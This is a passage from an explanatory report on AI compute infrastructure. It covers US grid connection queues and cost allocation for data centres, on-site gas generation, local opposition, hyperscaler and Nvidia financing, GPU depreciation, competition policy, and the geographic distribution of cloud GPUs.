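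Developers can still pay to get around the queue by buying an old factory that already has a large connection, building their own power plant, or accepting an unreliable supply. ERCOT now offers faster connections to customers that let it reduce their consumption when local lines are full. If ERCOT cut the example data centre off completely for 100 hours a year, the owner would lose about $17 million in rent, far less than a year's delay would cost. Such flexible connections could also help elsewhere. The IEA's *Global electricity demand is set to grow strongly to 2030* counts more than 2,500 GW of projects stuck in queues worldwide, including power plants and storage, and estimates that flexible connections and better use of existing lines could make room for up to 1,600 GW of them.

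ERCOT has also begun to study projects in groups. In the first group, called Batch Zero, projects with suitable earlier studies keep the capacity they received in those studies. In spring 2027, the others may get all, part or none of the capacity they requested, and must then post financial security and prove that they control their site. A project that missed the July 2026 deadline cannot apply for the next group until summer 2027. Enverus, an energy data company, puts the required security at $50,000 per megawatt, or $5 million for the 100 MW example. That is enough to discourage a speculator with no backers, but it is very small compared with a year's rental income.

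On 3 August 2026 the governor of Texas, Greg Abbott, ordered an audit of data centres seeking a connection to the grid. ABC13's *Texas will audit up to 300 projects, mostly data centers* (2026) reported that it would cover 250 to 300 projects with a combined demand of 200 GW, more than twice the Texas grid's record load. Developers that do not disclose their ownership, finances, water use and effects on the community could lose access to the grid (Patel, *Abbott Orders Full Audit of Texas Data Center Interconnection Queue*, 2026). At least 43 data-centre companies publicly supported Abbott's approach, and they have reason to, because removing speculative projects moves serious ones forward in the queue.

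ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, stopped letting new large customers switch on until it had finished the data centre audit ordered by Governor Abbott, according to Interconnection.fyi. It aimed to finish by December (Walton (2026), *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor's data center audit by December*). Abbott's order also halted new permits (DCD, *Abbott halts new Texas data center permits pending ERCOT audit*). State environmental regulators had begun reviewing permits again by 18 November (Rains (2026), *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause*).

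The federal government wants to shorten the wait for grid connections. On 18 June 2026 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates transmission between states, ordered six regional grid operators to justify or change their rules for customers above 50 MW (Wilson and Li, 2026, *FERC Directs Grid Operators to Reform Procedures for Large Loads*). The orders set deadlines of 30 and 60 days, whereas a normal federal rule would have taken two to five years, American Action Forum estimates in *FERC Data Center Orders Accelerate Grid Connection*. Texas is not affected because its grid is largely outside FERC's jurisdiction.

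### Who pays for new lines and power plants

Utilities spread most of the cost of the grid over all their customers, so a data centre can lower its neighbours' bills or raise them. Suppose a utility has fixed costs of $1 billion a year and sells 10 TWh, or 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. A data centre that buys another 2.5 TWh lowers the fixed cost per kilowatt-hour to 8 cents if the grid has room for it. If the utility has to spend an extra $400 million a year on lines and power plants, that cost rises to 11.2 cents.

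Both outcomes have happened. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the consultancy Brattle found in 2025 that average electricity prices tended to rise less in states where demand had grown faster since 2019. But much of that growth used spare capacity, which is now running out in many places.

The greatest risk for other customers is that a utility builds for a data centre that never arrives or uses much less power than its developer promised. In July 2025 Ohio's utility commission approved a tariff for AEP Ohio, the utility that serves Columbus, to deal with this risk. New data centres above 25 MW must pay for at least 85 per cent of the capacity they sign up for, even if they use less. The obligation lasts up to 12 years, including four years for demand to build up. A developer must also show that it can pay, and owes a fee if it cancels.

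Suppose a data centre signs up for 200 MW but draws only 80 MW because its chips are late. If the grid charge is $8 per kilowatt a month, AEP Ohio needs $1.6 million a month to recover what it spent to supply the full 200 MW.

| Billing rule | Billed capacity | Monthly payment | Left for other customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual use | 80 MW | $640,000 | $960,000 |
| Earlier 60% minimum | 120 MW | $960,000 | $640,000 |
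| New 85% minimum | 170 MW | $1,360,000 | $240,000 |

After the commission approved the tariff, requests from data centres in AEP Ohio's area fell from about 30 GW to 13 GW. This is good evidence that many of the earlier requests were speculative, though some developers may have moved to places with easier terms.

The tariff covers AEP Ohio's wires but not the power plants, which other companies own. PJM, the grid operator for Ohio, Virginia and all or part of 11 other states, pays those companies to have enough capacity available and sets the price by auction. For the year from June 2025, that price rose from about $29 to $270 per megawatt-day, and the total cost rose from $2.2 billion to $14.7 billion. PJM's independent market monitor estimated that data centres, both existing ones and those in PJM's forecast, accounted for $9.3 billion of the total, by recalculating the auction result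 without them. Spread over the 67 million people in the region, that is nearly $140 each, although businesses pay part of it directly. Households paid for the price increase whether or not they lived near a data centre.

Virginia's regulators went further than Ohio's in November 2025. From 2027, new large customers of the utility Dominion must pay for at least 60 per cent of their contracted generation and 85 per cent of their share of the wires, for 14 years. In Texas, Abbott told regulators in June 2026 to make data centres pay for any new transmission they need and to ensure that connecting them lowers household rates. The second instruction is much harder to carry out than the first, because rates also depend on gas prices and storms.

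Developers do not always oppose such rules. Utility Dive reported in August 2026 that Microsoft had complained to FERC that agreements for data centres in Wisconsin failed to protect other customers. Utilities also have some control over which projects go ahead, because they decide who gets connected and on what terms. Also in August 2026, another developer, PowerHouse Hillwood, accused the Illinois utility ComEd of using its monopoly to kill a project.

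### Gas turbines on site

A data centre with its own power plant can open without waiting for new transmission lines. Enverus identified 23 Texas projects that had avoided the grid connection queue this way. Their demand is about 12 GW, roughly twice the large load that ERCOT counted as running in April. Some developers combine their own generation with grid power. Foley's *FERC Opens New Paths for Co-Located Loads in PJM* explains that a data centre with its own generation could accept a weaker right to draw power from PJM's grid, and so avoid paying for expensive grid upgrades and waiting for them to be built.

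Most companies that generate their own power for data centres choose gas because turbines can run day and night and fit on a small site. A plant without a grid connection also needs spare turbines. For instance, supplying 200 MW from 50 MW turbines takes at least five, so that one can be out of service. Larger, more efficient turbines have long waiting lists, so some companies use smaller ones that they can get quickly but that burn more fuel for the same power.

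The best-known case is in Memphis, Tennessee, where Elon Musk's company xAI opened its Colossus data centre in 2024. The company ran up to 35 gas turbines there before the county gave it an air permit. County officials said temporary turbines could run for up to a year without a permit, but environmental lawyers disputed this. In July 2025 the county permitted 15 turbines. Researchers at the University of Tennessee used satellite data to estimate that peak levels of nitrogen dioxide, which irritates the lungs, had risen by 79 per cent immediately around the site. The city's air tests in June 2025 found no dangerous levels of the pollutants they covered, but they did not cover ozone, which forms from nitrogen oxides. Neither result establishes how much harm the turbines did, because the area already had heavy industry, and satellite data and several days of testing are poor substitutes for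 permanent monitors at ground level.

When a data centre generates its own power on site, grid engineers and utility commissions have less to decide, while a county health department may have to rule on a power plant large enough to supply a city. Other electricity customers avoid the cost of new lines, but people living near the plant are exposed to its exhaust and noise. Companies may still want a grid connection later, which would let them keep the turbines as backup and run them much less. If they stay off the grid, their plants can't supply anyone else during a shortage.

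The IEA projects that CO₂ emissions from data centres worldwide will rise by 70 per cent by 2030 (Kitson 2026, *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030*). Because their electricity use would roughly double over the same period, each kilowatt-hour would produce about a sixth less CO₂ on average than it does today. The reduction would be smaller if data centres relied on more gas turbines than the IEA expects.

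### Voters, councils and secrecy

On 3 November 2026, voters in ten American states decided 41 local measures on data centres and favoured restriction in 40 of them. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a proposal for extra reviews. Bonatesta (2026), in *Voters favored limiting data center development*, counts five full bans, twelve partial bans and three six-month moratoriums among the results. Grove City, Ohio, will hold a vote on any development that needs more than 50 acres, 20 MW or 500,000 gallons of water a day.

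Nine of the 40 measures, including all seven in Illinois, were advisory, so the count overstates the measures' binding effect. The 41 places were also not a random sample, because people seldom petition against data centres unless one has been proposed. However, Trapnell (2026), in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*, cites an October poll in which 71 per cent of Ohioans favoured a temporary ban on new construction. Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, connects the results to anger over utility costs and pollution, and to years of campaigning by Black environmental groups.

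No single town has as much power over compute as ASML, because a developer can build in the next county. Bans start to limit total compute when they cover the few places with spare grid capacity, or when a whole state adopts one.

Secrecy has added to the distrust. Developers often ask local officials to sign confidentiality agreements before naming the company behind a project. They have a fair commercial reason, since landowners would raise their prices if they knew a company like Amazon was buying. But officials then cannot tell residents who wants the land or how much water the project will use. The city of The Dalles, Oregon, sued a newspaper in 2021 to keep Google's water use secret. It gave up the lawsuit a year later, and the records showed that Google had used 355 million gallons in 2021, more than a quarter of the city's total. The Texas audit asks developers for much the same information.

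Ireland faced this conflict earlier than most American states. Data centres used 5 per cent of the country's metered electricity in 2015 and 22 per cent in 2024. The grid operator, EirGrid, effectively stopped accepting new ones around Dublin in 2021, and in 2024 South Dublin County Council refused Google permission for another, partly because the grid lacked capacity. In December 2025 a national policy allowed new connections again, on strict conditions. New data centres must have generation or storage, on site or nearby, that can match their demand. Many American companies build on-site plants to avoid waiting for a grid connection, but in Ireland this capacity is compulsory and must also be able to supply the grid. After a transition period, new data centres must also meet 80 per cent of their annual consumption from new Irish renewable sources.

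### What communities have gained

The best evidence on local benefits comes from Virginia, which has the world's largest cluster of data centres. A 2024 study by JLARC, the state legislature's research arm, found that in five counties with established data-centre industries, the share of local revenue that came from data centres ranged from under 1 per cent to 31 per cent. It credited the industry with 74,000 jobs in the state, most of them related to construction. A typical building employs about 1,500 people at the height of construction and about 50 once it is open.

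States give up a lot of revenue to attract these projects. More than 30 exempt data-centre equipment from sales tax. At the Texas state rate of 6.25 per cent, an exemption on $10 billion of servers saves the owner $625 million, and the owner saves again each time it replaces them. Virginia's exemption cost the state $928 million in the 2023 fiscal year. Governor Greg Abbott recommended in June 2026 that Texas end its exemption, according to a headline carried with The Gilmer Mirror's *As data centers seek to tap Texas’ energy* (2026). In November, voters in Perry, Ohio, required developers that want certain tax breaks to give the community a financial guarantee.

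JLARC also found that most Virginia data centres used no more water than a large office building, though a few used far more. The findings from The Dalles and Virginia are both valid, so a national average is little help in judging whether a particular town should worry. That depends on the cooling design and how much water the town has.

A county keeps the property tax from its data centres, while customers throughout PJM's region share the higher price of generating capacity. A county board can therefore approve a project that benefits its own residents but leaves everyone else in the region slightly worse off. Yet even Loudoun County, the largest beneficiary, where data centres supply that 31 per cent, voted in September 2026 to pause new applications, DCD reported.

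## Who owns compute, who finances it and on what terms it is rented

The company that builds a data centre in Loudoun County may lease it to a cloud company, which fills it with accelerators and rents them to an AI developer. All three have to commit money years before the developer's customers pay for anything. The contracts that share this risk among them also determine who gets the chips.

### Owners and users

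Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Google alone had about a quarter of the world total, or some 5 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). The other 29 per cent belongs to neoclouds, Chinese companies, Elon Musk's SpaceX (which now owns xAI) and many smaller buyers. Governments own very little directly. JUPITER in Germany, Europe's fastest supercomputer, has about 24,000 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation, roughly 0.1 per cent of the world total.

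Companies seldom publish how many chips they buy, so Epoch AI estimates the numbers from sales. Analysts estimate that Microsoft accounted for 19 per cent of Nvidia's total revenue through 2024, or roughly 21 per cent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue. Epoch AI then checks such shares against each company's capital spending. It raised Meta's share for 2025 from 11 to about 13 per cent because the lower figure would have meant that Meta was spending a shrinking part of its budget on Nvidia chips during an AI boom. It credits Google and Amazon with all the chips they design themselves. The combined figure is more reliable than the figures for individual companies, because Nvidia has repeatedly disclosed that its largest cloud customers provide about half of its data-centre revenue.

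If Google has 25 per cent and the other four share 46 per cent, the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI) for ownership is somewhere between 1,150 and 1,700, plus a little for the smaller owners. That is probably below the US threshold of 1,800 for a highly concentrated market. But the index includes chips that nobody else can rent, because Meta keeps most of its compute for its own products and Google also reserves much of its compute for itself.

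The list of the biggest AI developers differs from the list of the biggest compute owners. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five of these developers used, mainly from their statements about electrical power and from financial filings.

| Developer | Compute used, December 2025 (H100-equivalents) | 90% range | Who owns it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Almost all rented |
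| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | Almost all rented |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Mainly Meta |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | Mainly SpaceX |

These add up to about 6.1 million, less than a third of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents that chipmakers had sold. Epoch AI infers that leading developers can still increase their compute faster than the world's total stock grows by taking a larger share of it, but that they can't keep doing so for many more years.

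Owners also rent from one another. Epoch AI notes that Meta has cloud contracts with Google and the neocloud CoreWeave, and that Microsoft rents from neoclouds and passes some of the capacity on to its own customers. SpaceX rents to Anthropic and Google, whose models compete with its own.

### Who pays for the building

*Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that four hyperscalers spent over $210 billion on capital projects in the third quarter of 2026, 84 per cent more than a year earlier. They raised their planned spending for the year by at least $80 billion between January and October.

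| Company | 2026 plan in January | 2026 plan in October |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Google | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | $140 billion or more (estimate) | $170 billion |
| Meta | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Total | $640 billion or more | $720–740 billion |

The four companies' total is nearly three times what they spent two years ago, according to *AI spending surge puts tech giants' cash flow under scrutiny* (Chang, 2026). The total overstates their spending on AI because Amazon's figure includes warehouses. Even so, the companies' free cash flow, the cash left after running costs and capital spending, fell from $209 billion to $62 billion over the year to September. In the third quarter it was negative at Amazon, Google and Meta.

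The companies have promised much more than they have spent. *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg count of future commitments at these four companies and Oracle. 凤凰网 breaks the total into $1.3 trillion in leases and $1.9 trillion in other purchases, including energy and equipment. Google accounts for more than $1 trillion. These totals include commitments unrelated to AI, such as Amazon's content licences.

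Little of this appears as debt, because a company normally puts a lease on its balance sheet only when the lease begins. Telecompaper's *AI investment pushes hidden liabilities at US tech giants* cites an estimate by the newspaper Nikkei that five US technology companies have $1.65 trillion of obligations outside their balance sheets, against $1.35 trillion of reported debt. For example, Fitzgerald reports that Meta will provide $8.2 billion, or 20 per cent, of the expected $41 billion cost of its data centres in Louisiana and Texas. Outside investors supply the other $32.8 billion, and Meta will pay them back through rent that starts in 2028 and 2029.

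Neoclouds have no advertising or retail business to pay for construction, so they depend on customers' commitments to fund it. CoreWeave had 1.5 gigawatts of power in use in mid-2026 and contracts for 3.7, according to The Energy Mag. Fortune (2026) reported in August that CoreWeave had $104.2 billion of signed business it had not yet billed, about ten years' revenue at its current rate. That backlog includes firm obligations and other amounts that CoreWeave estimates it will eventually earn (Gerut, 2025).

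### What customers sign

A customer who rents GPUs on demand can stop at any time, but may find none available later. Customers who need thousands of GPUs together usually reserve them for one to five years under take-or-pay contracts, which require them to pay for the capacity even if they don't use it.

Suppose a start-up reserves 1,000 GPUs for a year at $2.35 an hour, for a total of $20.6 million. If it keeps them busy 60 per cent of the time, each hour that it actually uses costs $3.92. Had it been able to rent on demand at $3.50, it would have saved money. The reservation is cheaper only if

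u > p_r / p_d

where u is the share of hours the customer uses, p_r is the reserved price and p_d is the on-demand price. Here the threshold is 67 per cent. A large developer can run experiments whenever its users are asleep, so it passes that threshold more easily than a small one.

Cloud providers use credits to attract start-ups at an earlier stage. A provider may give a new company $100,000 of computing that costs perhaps $40,000 to supply. The start-up builds its first product with the credits, and by the time they run out, its engineers have learned the provider's tools and stored their data in its cloud.

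Cloud companies have also bought shares in the largest developers. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) obtained the contracts for three such partnerships, Microsoft's with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's with Anthropic, and its staff described them in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (January 2025). The investors received shares or a part of future revenue, and in some cases rights to be consulted or to limit the developer's dealings with competitors. The developers received money and discounted compute, but had to spend a large part of the money on the investor's cloud.

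Exclusivity has since weakened in the best-known case, that of Microsoft and OpenAI. Microsoft was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider until January 2025, when it accepted a right of first refusal on new capacity instead. It gave up that right in October 2025, and OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. A month later, Microsoft and Nvidia said they would invest up to $15 billion in Anthropic, which committed to spend $30 billion on Microsoft cloud capacity running on Nvidia chips.

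Some contracts also give a developer revenue from compute it does not control. Customers can use OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through their partners' clouds. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* describes how Anthropic counts all the revenue from these sales as its own, then pays for the compute and gives the cloud company a share. Before 2026, OpenAI counted only 20 per cent of the revenue from its equivalent sales and did not pay for the compute. In either case, the developer may be unable to use those chips for research instead.

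### Nvidia as investor, guarantor and customer

Nvidia spent $58.1 billion on other companies' shares in the nine months to 25 October 2026, nearly twelve times as much as a year earlier, according to *Nvidia poured $58.1 billion into AI companies' stock in 9 months* (Osmonbekov, 2026). Many of these companies use Nvidia's chips, which raises the suspicion that Nvidia is financing purchases of its own products.

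In a hypothetical example, Nvidia invests $10 billion in an AI developer, which spends it all on Nvidia chips that cost $2.5 billion to make. Nvidia reports $10 billion of revenue and $7.5 billion of gross profit. Its cash has fallen by only $2.5 billion, and it holds shares for which it nominally paid $10 billion. If the developer could not otherwise have bought the chips, the sale depended on Nvidia's money and is not evidence of demand. During a shortage, however, another customer would have paid $10 billion for the same chips, so Nvidia has given up that sale and in effect paid the full $10 billion for its shares.

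Nvidia's revenue over those nine months was about $294 billion, so its share purchases equalled about a fifth of its sales. The purchases can therefore have directly funded at most about a fifth of those sales, and probably funded much less, since some of the money went to financiers and other companies that buy no chips. But an investment can also help a developer borrow more from others, and Nvidia has other ways of extending credit. Tunguz (2026) points out that Nvidia's average wait for payment rose from 45 to 60 days in the quarter to July. On sales of $96.2 billion a quarter, the extra 15 days amount to about $16 billion of additional credit to customers.

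Nvidia also supports the neoclouds that buy its chips, and can be supplier, guarantor and customer to the same one. In some cases it sells them the hardware, takes a share of what their customers pay, and guarantees their leases. It rents computing back from cloud companies for its own research, and its future commitments to neoclouds had reached $32 billion by October.

The largest guarantee is for the PORTS-Pike Technology Campus in Ohio. Peddie, in *Nvidia financial results for Q2’26–FY’27*, quotes its terms from Nvidia's filings with the Securities and Exchange Commission. The developer, SB Energy, is backed by the Japanese investor SoftBank. It will provide land, power and buildings for about 4.25 gigawatts, which OpenAI will lease for 20 years. Lenders might hesitate to finance such a project on the promise of a company less than 20 years old, so Nvidia guarantees up to $105 billion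 of OpenAI's obligations. With limited exceptions, the site will host only Nvidia's equipment.

Nvidia pays nothing at the start. The guarantee takes effect in phases as buildings become ready, beginning in the financial year that ends in January 2029, and it shrinks as OpenAI pays rent. If it shrank evenly over 20 years and OpenAI defaulted after five, about $79 billion would remain. Nvidia might recover part of that by finding another tenant.

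In return, Nvidia expects to sell about 1.5 million chips for the site in each generation, bringing in $150 billion to $200 billion. At its current gross margin of about 75 per cent, a single generation would earn it $112 billion to $150 billion in gross profit, more than the full value of the guarantee. But the guarantee covers only the site, so someone still has to pay for the chips.

OpenAI will pay its rent from customers' payments and from money provided by investors, including Nvidia and SoftBank. OpenAI also agreed in January 2026 to put $500 million into SB Energy. Because of these ties, the tenant, the landlord's owner and the guarantor will all lose money at the same time if OpenAI's revenue disappoints.

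Nvidia's guarantees came to $118 billion by October, up from $108.5 billion a quarter earlier. International Business Times' *Nvidia's AI Financing Guarantees Hit $118 Billion* (2026) describes this as a maximum, which Nvidia would owe only if partners defaulted and other conditions applied. But the part outside Ohio grew from $3.5 billion to about $13 billion in three months. Nvidia has also announced plans with Apollo, BlackRock and four other financial firms to raise more than $500 billion from outside investors, subject to final agreements.

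### Borrowing against chips that age

CoreWeave made borrowing against GPUs a standard way to finance a neocloud. In 2023 it raised $2.3 billion with its H100s as collateral. In a typical GPU-backed loan, the neocloud sets up a separate company that owns the GPUs and holds the customer's take-or-pay contract. The customer's rent goes to the lender first and then to the neocloud. If payments stop, the lender can take both the chips and the contract. Lenders rely less on the chips as collateral when the customer has better credit.

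How long a GPU stays useful affects the owner's accounts and the lender's risk. Accountants spread the cost of equipment over its expected life and call the yearly charge depreciation. Suppose a neocloud pays $40,000 for a GPU and its share of a server. It collects $17,500 a year in rent and spends $5,000 on power, staff and space, which leaves $12,500. It has borrowed $30,000 and repays $6,000 a year, so it owes $12,000 after three years. The resale value falls in a straight line to zero.

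| Useful life | Depreciation a year | Annual profit before interest | Resale value after three years | Lender's shortfall if the neocloud defaults then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 years | $6,667 | $5,833 | $20,000 | None |
| 4 years | $10,000 | $2,500 | $10,000 | $2,000 |
| 3 years | $13,333 | −$833 | $0 | $12,000 |

The neocloud receives the same cash in the first three years whatever useful life its accountants assume for the chip. If they assume six years and the chip lasts four, the company overstates its profits until it writes off the remaining $13,333. The lender also faces a risk that the table leaves out, because a customer is most likely to default when demand for AI is weak, which is also when second-hand GPUs fetch the least.

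Google told investors that its servers and networking equipment generally last six years and made up about 65 per cent of its spending on technical infrastructure in the third quarter. If the same share applied to the four companies' $720 billion of spending, one year's purchases would add $78 billion a year to their depreciation when spread over six years, or $156 billion a year when spread over three.

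In November 2025 the investor Michael Burry accused large technology companies of depreciating their equipment over too many years. He estimated that this would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. Amazon had already lent this view some support at the start of 2025, when it cut the assumed life of some servers from six years to five, citing the pace of AI development. But Meta lengthened its own estimate to five and a half years at the same time.

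The H100 so far supports the longer estimates of chip life. It went on sale in 2022, and its rental price was still rising in early 2026. Owners can also move old chips from training to less demanding work. But the price rose during a shortage. If newer chips become plentiful, a data centre with a fixed supply of electricity may replace H100s that still work, because a new chip does more with the same power. The six-year assumption therefore depends partly on how long the shortage lasts.

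### The dispute over whether spending is excessive

Those who think the spending is reasonable can point to customers who are still waiting for compute. CoreWeave's chief executive, Michael Intrator, said in August that its near-term capacity was effectively sold out. Fortune (2026) reported that Colette Kress, then Nvidia's finance chief and now its interim chief executive, told investors that leading AI developers' growth was limited by compute, not demand. Amazon thinks its cloud revenue can grow by more than 40 per cent in both 2027 and 2028, which would nearly double it.

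Kress has also argued that Nvidia no longer depends on a few giants, since other customers will make up roughly half of its data-centre business (Fortune, 2026). In the quarter to October, these customers accounted for $47.5 billion of the $107.6 billion in data-centre revenue, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). This is weaker evidence of independent demand than it appears, because Nvidia's category includes neoclouds that rent to Microsoft and Meta, and some of the hyperscalers' own cloud business.

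Sceptics reply that sold-out chips do not prove that anyone can use them profitably. Meta, for example, says its agent, Muse, takes a lot of compute to run, and expects to make it more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year so that it can be profitable at scale. James Kisner of Water Tower Research told Osmonbekov that Nvidia is "double exposed", because a slump would reduce both its chip sales and the value of its investments.

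*The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* draws a comparison with the telecommunications boom of the late 1990s, when investors overpaid for infrastructure that remained valuable after prices collapsed. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because optical fibre from 1999 could carry traffic for decades, whereas most of the money in a data centre goes into equipment that lasts a few years. The building and the power connection, like fibre, last longer.

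There is strong evidence of current demand, but it is much less certain that the spending will pay for itself. The main worry is long leases. Some of Meta's run for as long as 30 years, five times the assumed life of Google's servers, so companies have committed to sites without knowing what they will earn from the later generations of chips inside them. A hyperscaler with a profitable core business could survive a bad guess about those earnings, but a neocloud might not survive if its biggest customer stopped paying.

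### From ownership to market power

Foreclosure, or denying compute to a rival developer, is profitable for a cloud company only if enough of the rival's customers switch to the company's own model. Suppose the company earns $1 an hour on each of 10,000 GPUs rented to the rival, or $87.6 million a year. The rival earns $400 million a year from its own customers, after costs. If it lost the GPUs and could not replace them, some of those customers would move to the cloud company's model. Foreclosure would be profitable if they brought more than 22 per cent of the $400 million with them.

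During a shortage, however, the cloud company can rent the 10,000 GPUs to someone else the same day, so refusing the rival costs it almost nothing. The rival also has a harder time finding a replacement. The risk of foreclosure is therefore greatest when capacity is sold out, although a provider that cut off one developer would frighten other developers.

So far, owners of compute have mostly been willing to rent it to their rivals. Anthropic used over a million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 while owning hardly any, and Google supplied some of them even though it sells the competing Gemini models. This is good evidence against a general refusal to supply. However, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia have all invested in Anthropic or agreed to do so. Suppliers may refuse a newcomer that does not want to sell them shares.

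Bundling is a less drastic way to use the same power. If Nvidia promised earlier delivery of scarce GPUs to customers who also bought its networking equipment, a rival maker of network switches could offer a lower price and still lose the order. In 2024, the press reported that the US Justice Department was asking whether Nvidia penalised buyers who also used competing chips. Nvidia said it wins on merit.

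Preferential supply can begin with the manufacturers that supply Nvidia. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia amassed $530 billion in financial guarantees to corner the AI market* argues that Nvidia's advance buying denies its rivals enough capacity at TSMC and other manufacturers. The headline is misleading because most of the $530 billion is promises to buy, not guarantees. But secwatch.observer's summary of Nvidia's filing shows that the company's supply commitments alone rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in one quarter. Nvidia expects to sell $130 billion of products in the next quarter, so it has ordinary reasons to order parts, but its orders can still shut out smaller chip designers.

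The Ohio lease raises a similar issue because it reserves 4.25 gigawatts of power almost entirely for Nvidia's equipment for up to 20 years. AMD or Google would struggle to find another site that size.

Switching costs discourage customers from changing cloud providers. Cloud companies often charge for moving data out, but this is usually a small expense for an AI developer. Moving 10 million gigabytes at 5 cents each costs $500,000, which is 1% of annual compute spending for a company that spends $50 million a year. Rewriting software for different chips and paying out the rest of a take-or-pay contract can cost far more. FTC staff identified both technical and contractual obstacles to switching, and added that cloud partners can learn sensitive technical and commercial information about developers that may compete with them.

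In *Concentrating Intelligence* (2025), the economists Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra examine the same problem in the market for AI models. They describe competition among developers as fierce but expect economies of scale to push the market towards concentration. Training is a large fixed cost, so the developer with the most users can have the lowest training cost per user. If the leading developer also learns faster from its users, one or two companies may come to dominate. Vertical integration, in which one company owns both the compute and the model, could then allow that company to use its power in one market to gain power in the other.

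### How well the remedies would work

Merger review is the most familiar tool, but many of these partnerships fall outside it because the investor buys influence without control. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) decided in March 2025 that it could not review Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI as a merger, because Microsoft had not gained control of OpenAI's commercial policy. The OECD wants authorities to consider whether such arrangements warrant scrutiny as mergers or as anti-competitive agreements. Nvidia's planned purchase of Hugging Face, which hosts openly available AI models, is a more conventional case. An authority could examine whether Nvidia might steer developers there towards models and tools that work best on its own chips. Merger rules do not apply when a hyperscaler builds its own models, as Google has.

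A duty of non-discrimination would make cloud companies offer rivals the same terms as their own AI teams. Compliance is fairly easy to check for a published price, but much harder when there aren't enough GPUs, because somebody has to go without and the duty doesn't specify who. A regulator would have to approve a rule for sharing them out, such as a queue or an auction. It would also need to know how Google divides its chips between DeepMind and its cloud customers. Epoch AI's estimate of DeepMind's compute ranges from 1 to 2.5 million H100-equivalents, largely because outsiders can't see that division.

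Separating cloud businesses from model businesses would remove the motive to favour an in-house model, but it would also remove some real savings. Google's engineers design TPUs and Gemini together, and two separate companies would find it harder to share unfinished plans. Each company might also add its own profit margin, which in Spengler's example raises the price and halves sales. The companies could avoid this double margin through a contract with a fixed fee and a low price per GPU-hour, but a long exclusive contract would bring back much of the favouritism that the separation was meant to end.

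Portability rules help customers whose main obstacle is technical. Since September 2025, the European Union's Data Act has required cloud companies to help customers leave, and it bans switching charges from 12 January 2027. This should help an ordinary business with a lot of stored data. It will help an AI developer less if its software is tuned to one kind of chip, and not at all if it has no other provider to move to. Interoperability rules, which the OECD also suggests authorities consider, have the same limit.

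Supporters of integration argue that these remedies could slow the investment that would end the shortage. A company that uses its own data centres can build one without first signing a start-up to a five-year contract, and it can use the chips for its own work when customers leave. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* accepts that integration can lower costs and produce a more coherent service. This argument is persuasive for building and designing chips but weaker for exclusivity clauses, although even these can persuade an investor to fund a project.

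The OECD says competition authorities have taken limited enforcement action in AI infrastructure, and that most market studies have covered cloud services and models rather than the chips and components behind them. It also warns of offences that have little to do with Big Tech, such as contractors rigging bids for the many data centres being built.

Regulators have nevertheless begun several cases. Reuters reported in July 2024 that France's competition authority was preparing charges against Nvidia. In September 2025 China's regulator announced a preliminary finding that Nvidia had broken conditions attached to its purchase of the networking company Mellanox. Chips were by then already part of China's trade dispute with the United States. The FTC has been investigating Microsoft's cloud, software and AI businesses since late 2024.

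The cloud cases go furthest towards changing how companies rent out compute. A CMA inquiry found in July 2025 that fewer than 1 per cent of British customers switched cloud provider each year, and recommended that the CMA consider special rules for Amazon and Microsoft. In November 2025 the European Commission began investigating whether the same two companies' cloud services should come under the Digital Markets Act, aiming to finish within twelve months. The Act would let the Commission impose duties on them without first proving an abuse. It covers cloud computing but not chips, so it would not affect Nvidia's guarantees and supply contracts.

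## Which countries and researchers have access to compute

The European Union can set rules for Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds because neither company wants to lose its European customers. A smaller country has less bargaining power, but it can still enforce its laws on data centres within its borders. Many governments therefore spend public money to bring compute into their own countries. Most universities, by contrast, could rent compute from another country but cannot afford much of it.

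### What the Oxford census counted

*Compute North vs. Compute South* (Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, 2024) presents the first systematic map of AI compute in public clouds, which rent to anyone who can pay. In October 2023, the Oxford team used the websites of six hyperscalers, three American and three Chinese, to list their cloud regions. A cloud region is a group of connected data centres in one area, and customers choose which region to run their work in. For each region, the team noted whether customers could rent Nvidia's V100 (from 2017), its A100 (from 2020) or the H100, its best chip at the time.

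The six companies had 187 regions in 39 countries, and 101 of these regions, in 30 countries, offered GPUs. Some regions offered more than one type, so the chip columns overlap.

| Location | Regions with GPUs | With H100s | With A100s | With V100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 22 | 8 | 18 | 17 |
| China | 27 | 0 | 9 | 19 |
| All other countries | 52 | 1 | 21 | 45 |

The team called the 15 other countries with A100s or H100s the "Compute North", because developers could train models there. All except India are in the global North. Another 13 countries, the "Compute South", had only V100s, which suit running finished models better than training them. Every other country was in the "Compute Desert", with no AI compute from these six companies. Oddly, the labels put Taiwan in the Compute South, although TSMC makes nearly all the world's accelerators there, and the United Arab Emirates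 (UAE) in the Desert.

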